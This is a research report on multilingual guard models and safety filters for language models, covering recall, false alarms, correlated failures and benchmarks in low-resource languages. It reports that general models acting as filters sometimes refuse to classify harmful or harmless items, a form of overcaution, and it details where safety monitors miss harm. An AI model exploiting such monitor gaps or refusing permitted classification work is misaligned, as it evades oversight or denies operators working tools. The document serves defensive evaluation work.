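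### Judging harm in 28 languages

*RTP-LX* (de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models as judges of other people's text in 28 languages, using about 1,100 toxic passages in each. Professional translators adapted English passages to each culture, for example by replacing an American public figure with a local one. For most languages, the researchers added 50 to 100 passages that were offensive locally but contained no swear words. Three people rated each passage for overall toxicity and for seven kinds of harm, such as insults, violence and bias. The models then rated the same passages.

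The models looked better on simple accuracy than on kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Llama Guard had the highest accuracy of the ten but was second to last on weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily. Most of the passages were toxic, so a model could achieve high accuracy by repeating the same few labels. Human raters had an average kappa of 0.62 with one another, and GPT-4 Turbo, the closest model, was 0.22 lower. The models were fairly good at detecting violence, sexual content and insults but poor at detecting bias and subtle slights. Some were also too strict, and Gemma 2B wrongly flagged up to 40% of the harmless passages.

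In all ten models, agreement was lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, by up to about 10%. The drop is modest, but the study's low-resource languages were mostly ones like Danish, Thai and Hebrew, which have far more text online than Yoruba or Amharic. The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

Newer models still find these ratings hard to predict. Šuppa and Kopčan ran eleven models from 2026 on RTP-LX, which by then covered 38 combinations of language and region. They compared each model's prediction error with that of a simple rule that always gives the overall frequency of each rating:

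$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{model's error}}{\text{rule's error}}$$

A perfect model would score 1, and a model no better than the rule would score 0. The best model scored 0.071, and several did worse than the rule. The measure is strict, since it gives no credit for toxicity ratings that are close but not exact. Local toxicity ratings also differed from the English ratings of the same content in 54% of cases, so a model that judged every translation as it judged the English original would often be wrong by local standards.

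Deciding whether an answer gives dangerous help is probably easier than rating toxicity, and GPT-4o did fairly well at it in *IndicSafe*. But a model that reviews its own Hausa answers could still be as inconsistent across languages as the judges that Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested.

### Reviewing its own answer

A model that reviews its own output also has to recognise that the output was a mistake. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) asked ten open models whether they had intended responses that the researchers had tampered with to make them harmful. When the tampering changed whether the model refused, the models labelled an average of 25.3% of the responses as intended. No model was reliable, and even Qwen3 14B, the best at distinguishing altered from unaltered responses, labelled 12.7% of the altered ones as intended.

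A model's account of its own output can depend heavily on how the question is worded. Qwen3 14B disowned most of the altered responses when the researchers asked whether it had meant what it said, but it almost always answered no when they asked whether anyone had tampered with them. Tampering is unusual, and the study didn't vary the language, so these figures don't measure how well a model would review an ordinary answer in Hausa.

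How much self-review could help in a low-resource language depends partly on whether the model understood the request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* tested this distinction in its four smaller models, which answered using retrieved web pages. When the models understood a request in a lower-resource language, 71.0% of their answers were harmful, compared with 67.9% for the same requests in English. Self-review might catch some of these harmful answers, because the model understood what the user wanted. When the models had not understood the request, 53.7% of their answers were still harmful. A model that doesn't understand a request is much less likely to notice that its answer was dangerous.

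## How good must a filter be to make up for the model?

An external filter changes the outcome only for requests that the model would have answered. If the model refuses a harmful request anyway, it makes no difference whether the filter catches it too. Let $R$ be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and $c$ the filter's recall on the ones it answers. The share of harmful requests that get through is then

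$$L = (1 - R)(1 - c)$$

If a model answers 50 of 100 harmful requests and the filter catches 40 of those 50, 10% get through.

The first factor, how often the model produces harmful content, is easy to overlook. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) describes residual risk as the chance that a model generates harmful content and a guardrail then accepts it, but its formula takes the harmful content as given and so measures only the filter's miss rate, $1 - c$. A filter that misses 20% of harmful answers lets through answers to 2% of harmful requests if the model answers 10% of them, and to 12% if the model answers 60%.

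### Matching the stronger languages

The three open models that Aziz and colleagues tested refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones, so they answered 12.1% and 56.1%. To bring the low-resource languages down to 12.1%, a filter would have to catch

$$c = 1 - \frac{12.1}{56.1} \approx 78\%$$

of the harmful requests that the models answer. In medium-resource languages, where the models answered 21.1%, a recall of 43% would be enough.

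This assumes that the high-resource languages have no filter. If they have one with 95% recall, only 0.6% of harmful requests get through in those languages, and a filter in the low-resource languages needs about 98.9% recall to match that. Its miss rate has to be more than four times lower because the models answer more than four times as many harmful requests in the low-resource languages. But a filter can easily miss more outside English. The multilingual guard that Lenin and colleagues built missed 4.6% of harmful responses in English and 22.2% in Hindi.

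The 78% figure may be too high, because it counts every response that isn't a refusal as harmful. In *A Comparative Study on the Cross-Lingual Transfer of Composite Harms* (2026), models refused an average of 43.8% of harmful requests in Hindi and gave harmful answers to only 6.1%, while the remaining half of the responses were neither. If all non-refusals in high-resource languages were harmful but only half of those in low-resource languages were, the required recall would drop to 57%.

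Newer models answer far fewer harmful requests, but that doesn't necessarily lower the recall a filter needs to make one language as safe as another, which depends on the ratio between their rates of harmful answers. On one set of requests in *How I Aligned Your Model*, Olmo 3.1 32B gave harmful answers to 4.1% in English and 15.6% in Bengali. A filter would need a recall of 74% in Bengali to match unfiltered English.

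### Parity and absolute safety

Parity can be a demanding target even when the gap between languages is small. On the same set, Qwen3.5 27B gave harmful answers to 0.3% of requests in English and 0.9% in Amharic. A filter would need 67% recall in Amharic to remove this difference of 0.6 percentage points.

Parity also doesn't guarantee that little harm remains. If 12.1% of harmful requests got through in every language, the system would be equally safe in all of them but would still answer about one in eight. To let no more than 1% through in any language, an operator of the models above would need a filter with 91.7% recall in high-resource languages and 98.2% in low-resource ones.

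Reducing failures and closing the gap between languages can conflict. If the operator adds a filter with 80% recall in every language, the failure rate falls from 12.1% to 2.4% in high-resource languages and from 56.1% to 11.2% in low-resource ones. The gap shrinks from 44 percentage points to about 9, but the rate in low-resource languages is still more than four times as high. Withholding the filter from English speakers would narrow the gap further without making anyone safer.

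Of the 61 configurations that Zhang and colleagues tested, 22 were less safe in English than in low-resource languages. For such a model, parity would require a better filter in English. If the model answered 20% of harmful requests in English and 12% in Bengali, an English filter would need 40% recall to match unfiltered Bengali. A separate limit on harmful answers in each language is a more sensible target for an operator than parity. The ratio is still worth publishing because it shows whether some users get much less protection than others.

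### When the model and the filter miss the same requests

Developers usually publish a filter's recall on all the harmful requests in a test set, including those the model would refuse. The formula needs the recall on only the requests the model answers, which can be much lower. Here are invented results for 1,000 harmful requests in a low-resource language, using the 43.9% refusal rate.

| | Filter catches | Filter misses | Total | Recall |
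|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model refuses | 435 | 4 | 439 | 99% |
| Model answers | 365 | 196 | 561 | 65% |
| All requests | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 80% |

With the filter, 19.6% of harmful requests get through. An operator who relied on the overall recall of 80% would expect only 11.2%, slightly below the 12.1% that get through in high-resource languages without a filter. That estimate is too low because the overall recall includes requests the model would have refused anyway, and the filter catches almost all of those.

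Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give an exact formula for two safeguards that check the same input. Here one safeguard is the model's own ability to refuse. If the model answers a share $m$ of harmful requests and the filter misses a share $f$, the share that gets past both is

$$mf + r\,\sqrt{m - m^2}\,\sqrt{f - f^2}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between their failures. The first term is what an operator would expect if the failures were independent. In the example, $m$ is 0.561, $f$ is 0.20 and $r$ is about 0.42. That may look like a moderate correlation, but it is close to the highest possible value here, 0.44, because the two failure rates differ.

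However much the filter's failures overlap with the model's, the share of harmful requests that gets through can't exceed the filter's overall miss rate, which is 20% in this example. A filter with an overall recall of at least 87.9% would therefore guarantee parity with the unfiltered high-resource languages. In high-resource languages, a filter with 80% recall could be useless, because the models answer only 12.1% of harmful requests there, and all of those could be among the 20% that the filter misses.

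*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measured this overlap directly, though only in English. The target model was Gemma 4 31B, and each filter was set to flag 1% of ordinary harmless requests. The table covers the version of the test in which Gemma answered the most harmful requests, 340 of 647 at least once in eight tries. The last two columns, calculated from Karne's figures, show the share of all 647 requests that would get past both the model and the filter if their failures were independent, and the share that did.

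| Filter | Recall, requests refused | Recall, requests answered | Through, if independent | Through, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 45% | 50% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 32% | 39% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 24% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 22% | 24% |

Every filter did worse on the requests that Gemma answered, but by widely varying amounts. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the strongest of the four, assuming that its failures were independent of Gemma's would have caused an error of only about 2 percentage points. Low recall was a bigger problem than overlapping failures for all four filters.

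Adding more filters helped little. Of the 21 pairs among the seven filters and internal monitors that Karne tested, 15 missed the same requests more often than chance would predict. The best single filter let through 153 of the 344 requests that Gemma refused in one version of the test but answered in another. All seven together let through 184, because each had to flag fewer requests to keep the combined false positive rate at 1%. Retraining helped more. In a held-out test, Qwen3Guard caught 89% of the requests that Gemma answered, up from 24% before retraining, so overlapping failures are not inevitable.

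### Why failures might overlap across languages

None of the studies described here measures this overlap in a low-resource language, but there is reason to expect it because many guard models start from the same base models as the chatbots they protect. According to *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), Meta built Llama Guard 3 on Llama 3.1, and WildGuard is built on Mistral 7B. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) lists ShieldGemma as a Gemma 2 model. In both Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, harmful requests had lower harmfulness scores in low-resource languages, so a guard built on either would start with the same weak signal.

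A guard might still use a weak sign of harm better than the model does, because it only has to label a request and its developers can train it to respond to such signs. But they need suitable examples, and *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* notes that the multilingual data for recent guards consists largely of machine translations of English safety data. Two guards built on different base models could therefore share the same gaps.

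Models from different companies also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. This is only indirect evidence about filters. A filter's verdict is either safe or unsafe, so two filters that are both wrong about a request always agree. The measure leaves out how often both are wrong about the same request, which is what matters for filters.

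Taking a vote among models may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. A filter system that blocked a request whenever any member flagged it could catch harmful requests that most members missed, but it would also block every harmless request that any member flagged by mistake.

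Some requests may be hard for any system. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around an older open model under deliberate attack. Among pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard model, accounting for how readily the unprotected model answered each request removed 71% of the association between failures. A guard from another model family should help if failures overlap because of a shared base model, but it may achieve little if a Yoruba request is hard because few systems have seen much Yoruba.

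### The cost in false alarms

Raising a filter's recall usually means flagging more harmless requests. Suppose people send 10,000 requests in a low-resource language, 1% of them are harmful, and the filter has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 4%. That false positive rate is close to the 4.3% that *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports for the smaller version of its request filter.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
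|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 396 | 9,504 | 9,900 |

Only 17% of the flagged requests are harmful. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, the filter would catch 8 harmful requests in every 10,000 requests and wrongly flag about 400 others. If 1% of requests were harmful, as originally assumed, the filter would need a false positive rate of about 0.8% or lower to have no more false alarms than catches.

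Test sets hide this problem because harmful items probably make up a far larger share of them than of ordinary traffic. In the multilingual test that Lenin and colleagues used, 16.6% of responses were unsafe, and about three quarters of the responses that their guard flagged were unsafe. If only 1% of responses were unsafe, with the same recall and false positive rate, about 13% of flagged responses would be unsafe. The false positive rate might be lower in ordinary use, though, since the harmless items in a safety test often resemble harmful ones.

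The model would have refused some of the 80 harmful requests anyway. If it refuses 43.9% of them and its failures are independent of the filter's, the filter prevents about 45 harmful answers, with roughly nine false alarms for each. If the filter catches only 65% of the requests the model answers, it prevents about 36, with roughly eleven false alarms for each. In a high-resource language, where the model answers only 12 of the 100 harmful requests, the filter would prevent about 10 harmful answers, again assuming independent failures, with about 41 false alarms for each. A filter with the same error rates is therefore easier to justify in the languages where the model is weakest.

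People who write in low-resource languages already get more wrongful refusals. The three models refused 9.8% of their harmless requests. If the filter's errors were independent of the model's, adding the filter would raise that share to 13.4%. An operator could send flagged requests to human reviewers instead of blocking them, but would need reviewers who read the language.

### What input and output filters can see

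In a language the model handles poorly, an input filter depends on the same kind of understanding that may have failed in the model. An output filter can also use the response, which is often longer than the request and may state the harmful content more plainly. It can let a response through if it is garbled or useless, whereas an input filter would block the request because it can't check whether the model could have helped.

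An output filter trained mainly in English would have an advantage when a model answers a non-English prompt in English. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that a model frequently failed or switched to English on a translation test when the prompt was in languages such as Fon, Tigrinya, Oromo and Bambara. The advantage isn't reliable, though, because Llama 3.1 8B almost always answered in the language of the request.

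Output filters can also catch a failure that input filters cannot detect. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that models sometimes gave a warning or an outright refusal and then immediately provided the harmful information. A filter that relied on the opening refusal would miss the harmful information, as the study's automated judge sometimes did.

Judging responses may be harder than judging requests, however. On three English test sets that label both, the request filter from Lenin and colleagues had a higher F1 than their response filter. The difference was small on one set (98.7 against 96.4) and large on another (95.9 against 71.9). Part of the large difference may arise because F1 tends to fall when fewer items are harmful, and only 16.7% of the responses in that set were harmful. But the share of harmful items doesn't explain why the response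 filter missed 30.1% of the harmful responses there.

Filters that score a response as the model writes it are also harder to train outside English. In the English training data, the developers marked where each harmful response became harmful. The multilingual data had only one label for each whole response, so they trained the multilingual filter to treat every unsafe response as unsafe from its first word. The filter therefore had no non-English examples of a response that starts out harmless and becomes dangerous later.

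An output filter's recall is easier to use in the formula if it was measured on harmful responses from the model the filter will protect, in the right language. Such a test includes only requests that the model answered, so the result already accounts for the overlap. Recall measured on another model's responses, or on responses in English, doesn't account for it. A filter that is less capable in a language than the model it protects can miss harm that the model understands well enough to produce, whether the filter reads requests or responses.

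## How well do existing filters work outside English?

Guard models vary widely in how well they work outside English. On one test in 17 languages, the weakest guard caught 34% of harmful requests and the best caught 89%. Scores in African languages are usually lower. Some of this variation comes from which languages a guard was trained on, and some from tests that require guards to enforce rules they weren't trained on.

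### Building a guard model

To build a filter, a developer usually starts with an existing language model and trains it on examples labelled safe or unsafe until it labels new text correctly. People can label real conversations, but many developers now generate the examples. For *AprielGuard* (2025), researchers at the software company ServiceNow used language models to write all the training text, including uncensored models for some of the harmful material. They discarded near-duplicates and cases where a model had refused to write anything harmful. To limit false positives, they also kept many safe examples, which made up about 60% of the final 327,714.

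Most guards learn a fixed list of harms, such as violence and fraud. Dynamic guards, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, instead check text against a policy that the operator supplies with it. According to *AprielGuard*, commercial moderation services such as Google's Perspective and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety tend to rely on fixed policies and often fail to distinguish what the user wrote from what the model wrote.

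Operators can choose how cautious some guards are. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, for example, labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe, and the operator decides whether controversial text counts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

### Adding languages by translation

The most common way to add a language is to translate English training data. *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) did this to add Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Thai to an Nvidia guard. A language model picked out the examples tied to a particular culture. Another model rewrote them in English for each target culture, for instance by changing an ethnic joke to be about a group that is the butt of similar jokes in India. Four models then voted on whether each rewritten example was safe, and the researchers kept it only if the result matched the original label. Google Translate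 then translated the examples into the other languages. Finally, the researchers translated each example back into English and discarded it if an English guard now gave it a different label.

The table shows how F1 changed as they added each kind of data. (F1 scores in this section run from 0 to 100.)

| Training data | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| English only | 64.22 |
| With translations into eight languages | 81.69 |
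| With cultural adaptation as well | 82.78 |
| With requests designed to get past safeguards as well | 83.12 |
| With further quality filtering | 84.17 |

These are averages over eight sets of results in up to nine languages, including English. Translation produced most of the improvement. Cultural adaptation added about one point on average but lowered two of the eight scores. PolyGuard, a guard trained on 1.9 million examples in 17 languages, averaged 83.10 on the same tests.

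Joshi and colleagues also varied the number of training languages and tested each version in 17 languages. On requests in their own test set, F1 rose from 79.1 with two training languages to 84.3 with four, but increasing the number to twelve added only one more point. They concluded that their nine-language guard effectively supports more than 20 languages. The additional languages were mostly European, such as Italian and Danish, along with Korean and Hebrew, so this is weak evidence that the guard would work in Yoruba or Amharic.

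A guard may need only a little training text in other languages. Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025), in *MrGuard*, trained a guard on 30,000 English examples and 6,000 in Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Spanish. The guard writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and the later stages of its training introduced more slang and local references. On MultiJail, its F1 was 97.4 in languages it was trained on and 96.2 in languages it was not. WildGuard, which was trained only on English, scored 74.8 and 50.8 on the same two groups.

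Every request in MultiJail counts as harmful, so a guard can't make a false positive and its precision is always perfect. Recall then follows directly from F1, with both written as fractions:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{F_1}{2 - F_1}$$

By this formula, WildGuard caught about 60% of the requests in the first group of languages and 34% in the second. MrGuard caught about 95% and 93%. However, this test can't show how many harmless requests MrGuard would block.

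### A few languages for each cluster

Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, tried to cover 100 languages by training on 13. They started with XLM-R, a model whose pre-training covered 100 languages. They translated the MultiJail requests into all 100 and calculated the model's average activations for each language:

$$c_L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(x_{i,L})$$

Here $h(x_{i,L})$ stands for the activations for request $i$ in language $L$, and $N$ is the number of requests. The researchers grouped languages with similar averages, which gave eight clusters. They chose one or two languages per cluster that had more available text, and trained the guard on an English safety dataset translated into those languages. They expected training in Hindi, for example, to also help with Sindhi, which is in the same cluster.

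A guard trained only on Hindi averaged 86.1 in Sindhi, slightly higher than the 85.6 for a guard trained on Sindhi itself. The choice of language cluster may not matter much, though. On East and Southeast Asian languages, a Hindi-trained guard averaged 85.1 and a Chinese-trained guard 85.8.

The larger version of the finished guard had average F1 scores between 82.6 and 86.3 in 11 lower-resource languages that it had not trained on, including Hausa, Javanese and Sinhala, compared with 86.3 in English. These scores may overstate how well it works in those languages. On one of the six test sets, it scored 87.6 in Hausa and 82.8 in English. It is unlikely to distinguish harmful from harmless text better in Hausa than in English, so it may have flagged more Hausa text, which can raise F1 if a test has few harmless items. On the test set from the same source as its training data, which includes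 safe examples, its score fell from 85.2 in English to 78.3 in Hausa.

Both the training data and these tests in other languages came from machine translation, so the guard may have learned to recognise translated text better than text native speakers write. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge this problem. Their larger guard scored only 56.8 on natively collected cultural examples.

### Data from written rules

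*HaloGuard 1.0* started from a list of 46 rules rather than an existing dataset. Of these, 29 describe harmful requests and 17 describe harmless ones, and the paper divided them into 2,940 narrower categories. For each harmful category, a language model wrote harmful requests and harmless counterparts on the same topic with similar vocabulary. For example, a question about how to spread malware might be paired with one about how investigators detect it. Models then translated these pairs into 46 languages.

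The idea comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, an input filter and an output filter. Anthropic generated their training data from written rules about what is and isn't allowed. It has not released the weights, so outside researchers can't run the filters themselves, as they can with an open-weight guard model.

When the developers first added languages, they translated only the harmful requests, and the guard learned to treat any non-Latin script as a sign of danger. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Translating the harmless request in each pair as well reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it.

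Low-resource languages caused a different problem. The developers used a language model to check that each harmful request kept its meaning in translation. In a trial, the model rejected 29 of 30 Amharic translations that manual review and another automatic check found accurate. The developers turned off the model's check for several African languages, including Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. The model's weakness in Amharic therefore affected the training data of a filter meant to compensate for such weaknesses.

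The table shows the error rates of the smaller HaloGuard 1.0 on requests.

| Language | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.3% | 22.1% |
| Other European languages | 1.0% | 16.2% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 1.4% | 22.5% |
| Arabic | 2.0% | 22.9% |
| Hindi | 5.8% | 68.5% |
| Thai | 8.7% | 62.7% |

The report labels the last two rows "Indic" and "Southeast Asian", but they appear to cover only Hindi and Thai. Its overall averages match the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts, the multilingual test set released with PolyGuard, which includes no other languages from those groups. In both languages, the guard missed relatively few harmful requests but flagged about two thirds of harmless ones. A version five times larger still flagged more than half of the harmless requests and missed more harmful ones in both languages.

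*HaloGuard 1.0* compares these rates with the guard's 4.3% false positive rate in English, but that figure comes from other, apparently easier, tests. The English row above is a fairer baseline. The guard does far worse than that in Hindi and Thai, and about the same or better in the other languages.

The developers attribute the problem partly to a shortage of harmful examples in these language groups, but their figures don't support this well. Harmful requests made up 28.7% of the Indic training data and 26.7% of the data for the European group, where the guard did much better.

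### Languages claimed and languages tested

Developers often count a language as supported because it was in the training data or because they expect the training to transfer to it. Bansal and Mishra say CREST supports 100 languages, but they published separate scores for only 14 of the 87 that the finished filter was not trained on. HaloGuard 1.0 was trained on seven African languages, but the published results include none of them. Qwen3Guard's developers claim the most, up to 119 languages and dialects.

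A shared pre-trained model can make a guard useful in languages its developers never tested, so these claims aren't necessarily false. But without a test in a given language, an operator can't know whether the guard will miss most harm or flag most harmless requests.

### Requests and responses in 17 languages

*SingGuard*, a 2026 paper on a guard from the Chinese company Ant Group, compares many guards on PolyGuardPrompts. It gives precision and recall but not the false positive rate, which can be calculated from them:

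$$\text{false positive rate} = \text{recall} \times \frac{1 - \text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \times \frac{\pi}{1 - \pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of items that are harmful. The paper's accuracy figures imply that it is about 43% for requests and 18% for responses.

| Guard | Recall, requests | False positive rate, requests | Recall, responses | False positive rate, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
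| SingGuard 8B | 89% | 10% | 88% | 5% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 87% | 9% | 85% | 6% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 75% | 3% | 71% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 64% | 2% | 65% | 20% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 58% | 2% | 57% | under 1% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 34% | 2% | 32% | under 1% |

The weaker guards rarely flag harmless requests but miss many harmful ones. *SingGuard* describes this as under-flagging outside English. Its averages include English and it does not report English separately, but another result in the paper allows a rough comparison. PolyGuardPrompts is largely translated from WildGuardMix, an English dataset. WildGuard's F1 on requests was 88.7 on the English dataset and 76.9 on PolyGuardPrompts. Qwen3Guard in strict mode scored 89.0 and 87.8, so its multilingual training seems to have removed most of the gap in these languages. ShieldGemma scored only 60.3 in English, so much of its weakness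 is unrelated to language.

Most of the guards had almost the same recall on responses as on requests. Their F1 scores on responses were often lower, mainly because fewer of the responses were harmful. WildGuard was the exception because it flagged about a fifth of the harmless responses. An operator who wants to filter responses therefore needs to check a guard's results on responses, even if the guard does well on requests.

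The same guards score much lower on RTP-LX, de Wynter and colleagues' set of toxic passages. Qwen3Guard caught 35% of the toxic requests in loose mode and 83% in strict mode. Both modes use the same model, so poor understanding of the languages can't explain most of the low score in loose mode. The model classified many of the missed requests as controversial, and loose mode lets controversial content through.

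RTP-LX also tests a different task from the one many guards are trained for. It tests whether a guard can detect toxic text, while many guards learn to detect requests for dangerous or illegal help. *HaloGuard 1.0* excludes RTP-LX for this reason, noting that a user who insults a chatbot isn't asking it to do anything harmful. A low score on RTP-LX can therefore reflect a guard's narrower definition of harm as well as weak language skills.

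All 17 languages in PolyGuardPrompts have a medium or large amount of text on the web, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well a guard works in the languages where the models it protects are weakest.

### Supplied policies in ten African languages

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight guards and seven general models in Akan, Ewe, Hausa, Igbo, Luganda, Nyanja, Swahili, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu. It started with difficult questions about local matters that 155 doctors, teachers, lawyers and other experts in six African countries had written for a Google project. For each question, GPT-5 wrote a policy of five to eight rules for how a chatbot should respond. Other models then wrote two conversations, one in which the chatbot followed the policy and one in which it broke at least one rule. The guard had to tell them apart.

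The researchers ran the test with everything in English, with an African-language conversation and an English policy, and with both in the African language. The table shows F1 for 11 of the 15 models.

| Model | All English | African conversation, English policy | All in the African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 671B (general) | 98.42 | 83.14 | 80.59 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.26 | 84.85 | 78.27 |
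| Llama 3.3 70B (general) | 98.51 | 87.62 | 76.50 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 82.06 | 67.79 | 75.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (general) | 96.17 | 77.32 | 69.68 |
| CultureGuard | 86.76 | 69.91 | 67.00 |
| PolyGuard | 58.31 | 60.53 | 60.90 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.11 | 81.48 | 51.96 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.70 | 30.32 | 41.84 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.22 | 44.50 | 37.61 |
| NeMoGuard | 36.94 | 1.77 | 1.41 |

Some guards did badly even in English because they can't use a written policy. Suppose a policy requires the chatbot to correct the belief that young people are immune to the harms of smoking. A response that politely agrees with the belief breaks the rule, but it contains no threats, hatred or criminal advice, so a guard with a fixed list of harms could reasonably call it safe. Llama Guard 3 scored 50.22 in English, while the general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B, which can follow a written policy, scored 96.17.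 Llama Guard 3's score is therefore weak evidence of how well it understands English. For such guards, the change in score between columns is more informative than the score itself.

PolyGuard's small rise outside English doesn't show that it works better in African languages. Each question produced one acceptable conversation and one violation, so roughly half of the conversations should be violations. A guard that flagged every conversation would catch every violation with a precision of 50%, for an F1 of about 67. PolyGuard scored lower than that in every setting. Abdullahi and colleagues found that it missed violations most often in English, so its higher score in African languages may just mean that it flagged more conversations. If half of the conversations are violations, CultureGuard's score with everything in the African language is also no better than it would get by flagging everything.

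The guards that can read a policy give clearer evidence. The score of gpt-oss-safeguard 20B fell by 12 points when only the conversation was in an African language, and by another 7 when the policy was too. The 120B version fell by 14 points and then by almost 30. Its general-purpose counterpart, gpt-oss-120b, also did badly when both were in the African language, but less so (64.61). The researchers suggest that the larger guard's safety training had fitted it too closely to English. The training did no harm when the policy was in English, since the guard then scored slightly higher than its counterpart whichever language the conversation was in. The problem seems to be reading a translated policy, which an operator can avoid by keeping the policy in English.

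Part of the drop may come from the translations, which the researchers produced with Google Translate. On an automatic quality measure, the Igbo conversations averaged 92 out of 100, but the Igbo policies averaged only 43. The researchers discarded any pair in which the conversation or the policy scored below 70. They set the cut-off with the help of native speakers of four languages, who each reviewed 20 pairs.

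The filtering left only 39 test items in Nyanja and 74 in Luganda. When everything was in the local language, error rates were highest in Nyanja (44%) and Luganda (42%), compared with 24% in Swahili. With 39 items, the margin of error for a single model is about 16 percentage points either way, so the exact order of the languages is uncertain.

### General models as filters

In the same policy test, large general models did about as well as the best dedicated guard. Azime and colleagues found a larger advantage for general models when testing filters on their African-language requests. Each filter labeled requests as safe or unsafe, with no special policy to read. About half of the requests were harmful, and native speakers had checked the dataset's labels.

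The scores here are weighted F1, which averages the scores for harmful and harmless requests. Random guessing would score about 50, and nearly half of the dedicated guards scored 53.1 or less. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harmful requests, while the other guards more often flagged harmless ones. ShieldGemma was among those others, though in PolyGuardPrompts it had missed two thirds of the harmful requests and rarely flagged harmless ones. An operator therefore can't assume that a guard will make the same kind of error in every language.

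Commercial general models mostly did well, with low rates of both errors, although DeepSeek V4 Flash scored about 15 points lower in the African languages than in English. The best open model, the African-adapted AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, scored 90.6 as a classifier, but its own responses to the same kind of request scored only 55.1 out of 100 for safety. The two scores measure different things, and clumsy language may have lowered the safety score. Still, the contrast suggests that a model can recognise many harmful requests in African languages that it doesn't handle safely, so a second copy of the same model could be a useful filter.

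Joshi and colleagues found the opposite. Their own guard beat every general model they tried, scoring 85.15 on requests, just ahead of the 84.60 scored by Llama 3.1 405B, a model about 50 times its size. The researchers point out that their guard had an advantage because it had trained on the same definitions of harm that the test used. Older guards lacked this advantage, and Llama Guard 3 scored lower than the general-purpose Llama 3.1 8B on both requests (71.78 versus 77.56) and responses (60.54 versus 78.54).

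The two studies also covered different languages, and Azime and colleagues tested newer general models. Together, the results suggest that a dedicated guard does best when its training covered the relevant languages and definitions of harm. Otherwise, a capable general model with clear instructions is often the better filter.

General models used as filters may refuse to classify harmful text, or their provider may block the request. When Azime and colleagues tested models as judges, Claude Fable 5 returned no verdict for 63% of harmful items in English and 71% in African languages. The figures were 5% and 36% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and about 0.1% in both cases for GPT-5.6 Sol. An operator could treat a missing verdict as a sign of harm, as Joshi and colleagues did with Llama 3.1 405B. But Claude Fable 5 also returned no verdict for 3% of harmless items in English and 11% in African languages,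 so this rule would wrongly block requests more often in African languages than in English.

Large models are also slow and expensive to run on every message, and long reasoning adds to the delay. In one test, *SingGuard* took 0.43 seconds per item when it gave a direct verdict and 7.28 seconds when it reasoned through the rules first. Its accuracy on ordinary text was similar either way.

A small specialised guard may be a cheaper option for African languages. Azime and colleagues trained one with about 270 million weights, starting from a model already adapted to African languages. They used training examples in ten languages, plus a larger set of English examples about African countries. The guard was competitive with others up to 30 times larger, though it still did better in English. The test used new scenarios, but the same language model wrote both the training and the test requests,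 so the guard may do less well on requests from real users.

### How measured recall compares with what a filter needs

For the open models in the previous section, a filter needed to catch 78% of the harmful requests they answered in low-resource languages to bring the rate of harmful answers down to the unfiltered rate in high-resource languages. A recall of 87.9% across all harmful requests would guarantee this, even if the filter's failures overlapped with the models' as much as possible. On requests in PolyGuardPrompts, SingGuard 8B has a recall of 88.6%, just above that level, and Qwen3Guard in strict mode is just below it at 87.1%. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard are below 78%. However, PolyGuardPrompts contains no low-resource languages, so these results don't show whether any of the filters would meet the requirement.

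For the African languages, Abdullahi and colleagues give F1 but not recall in their main results. If half of the conversations are violations, the two are related by

$$F_1 = \frac{2R}{1 + R + f}$$

where $R$ is recall and $f$ is the false positive rate. An F1 of 78.27, the score of gpt-oss-safeguard 20B with everything in the African language, could mean that it caught 64% of violations with no false positives. If it caught 78%, it must also have flagged about 21% of the acceptable conversations. Qwen3Guard's F1 of 41.84 means that it can't have caught more than 53%, however many acceptable conversations it flagged. That result partly reflects its inability to use the policy.

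HaloGuard 1.0 caught 94% of harmful requests in Hindi, but it would be unusable in that language if it also flagged two thirds of harmless requests in ordinary traffic.

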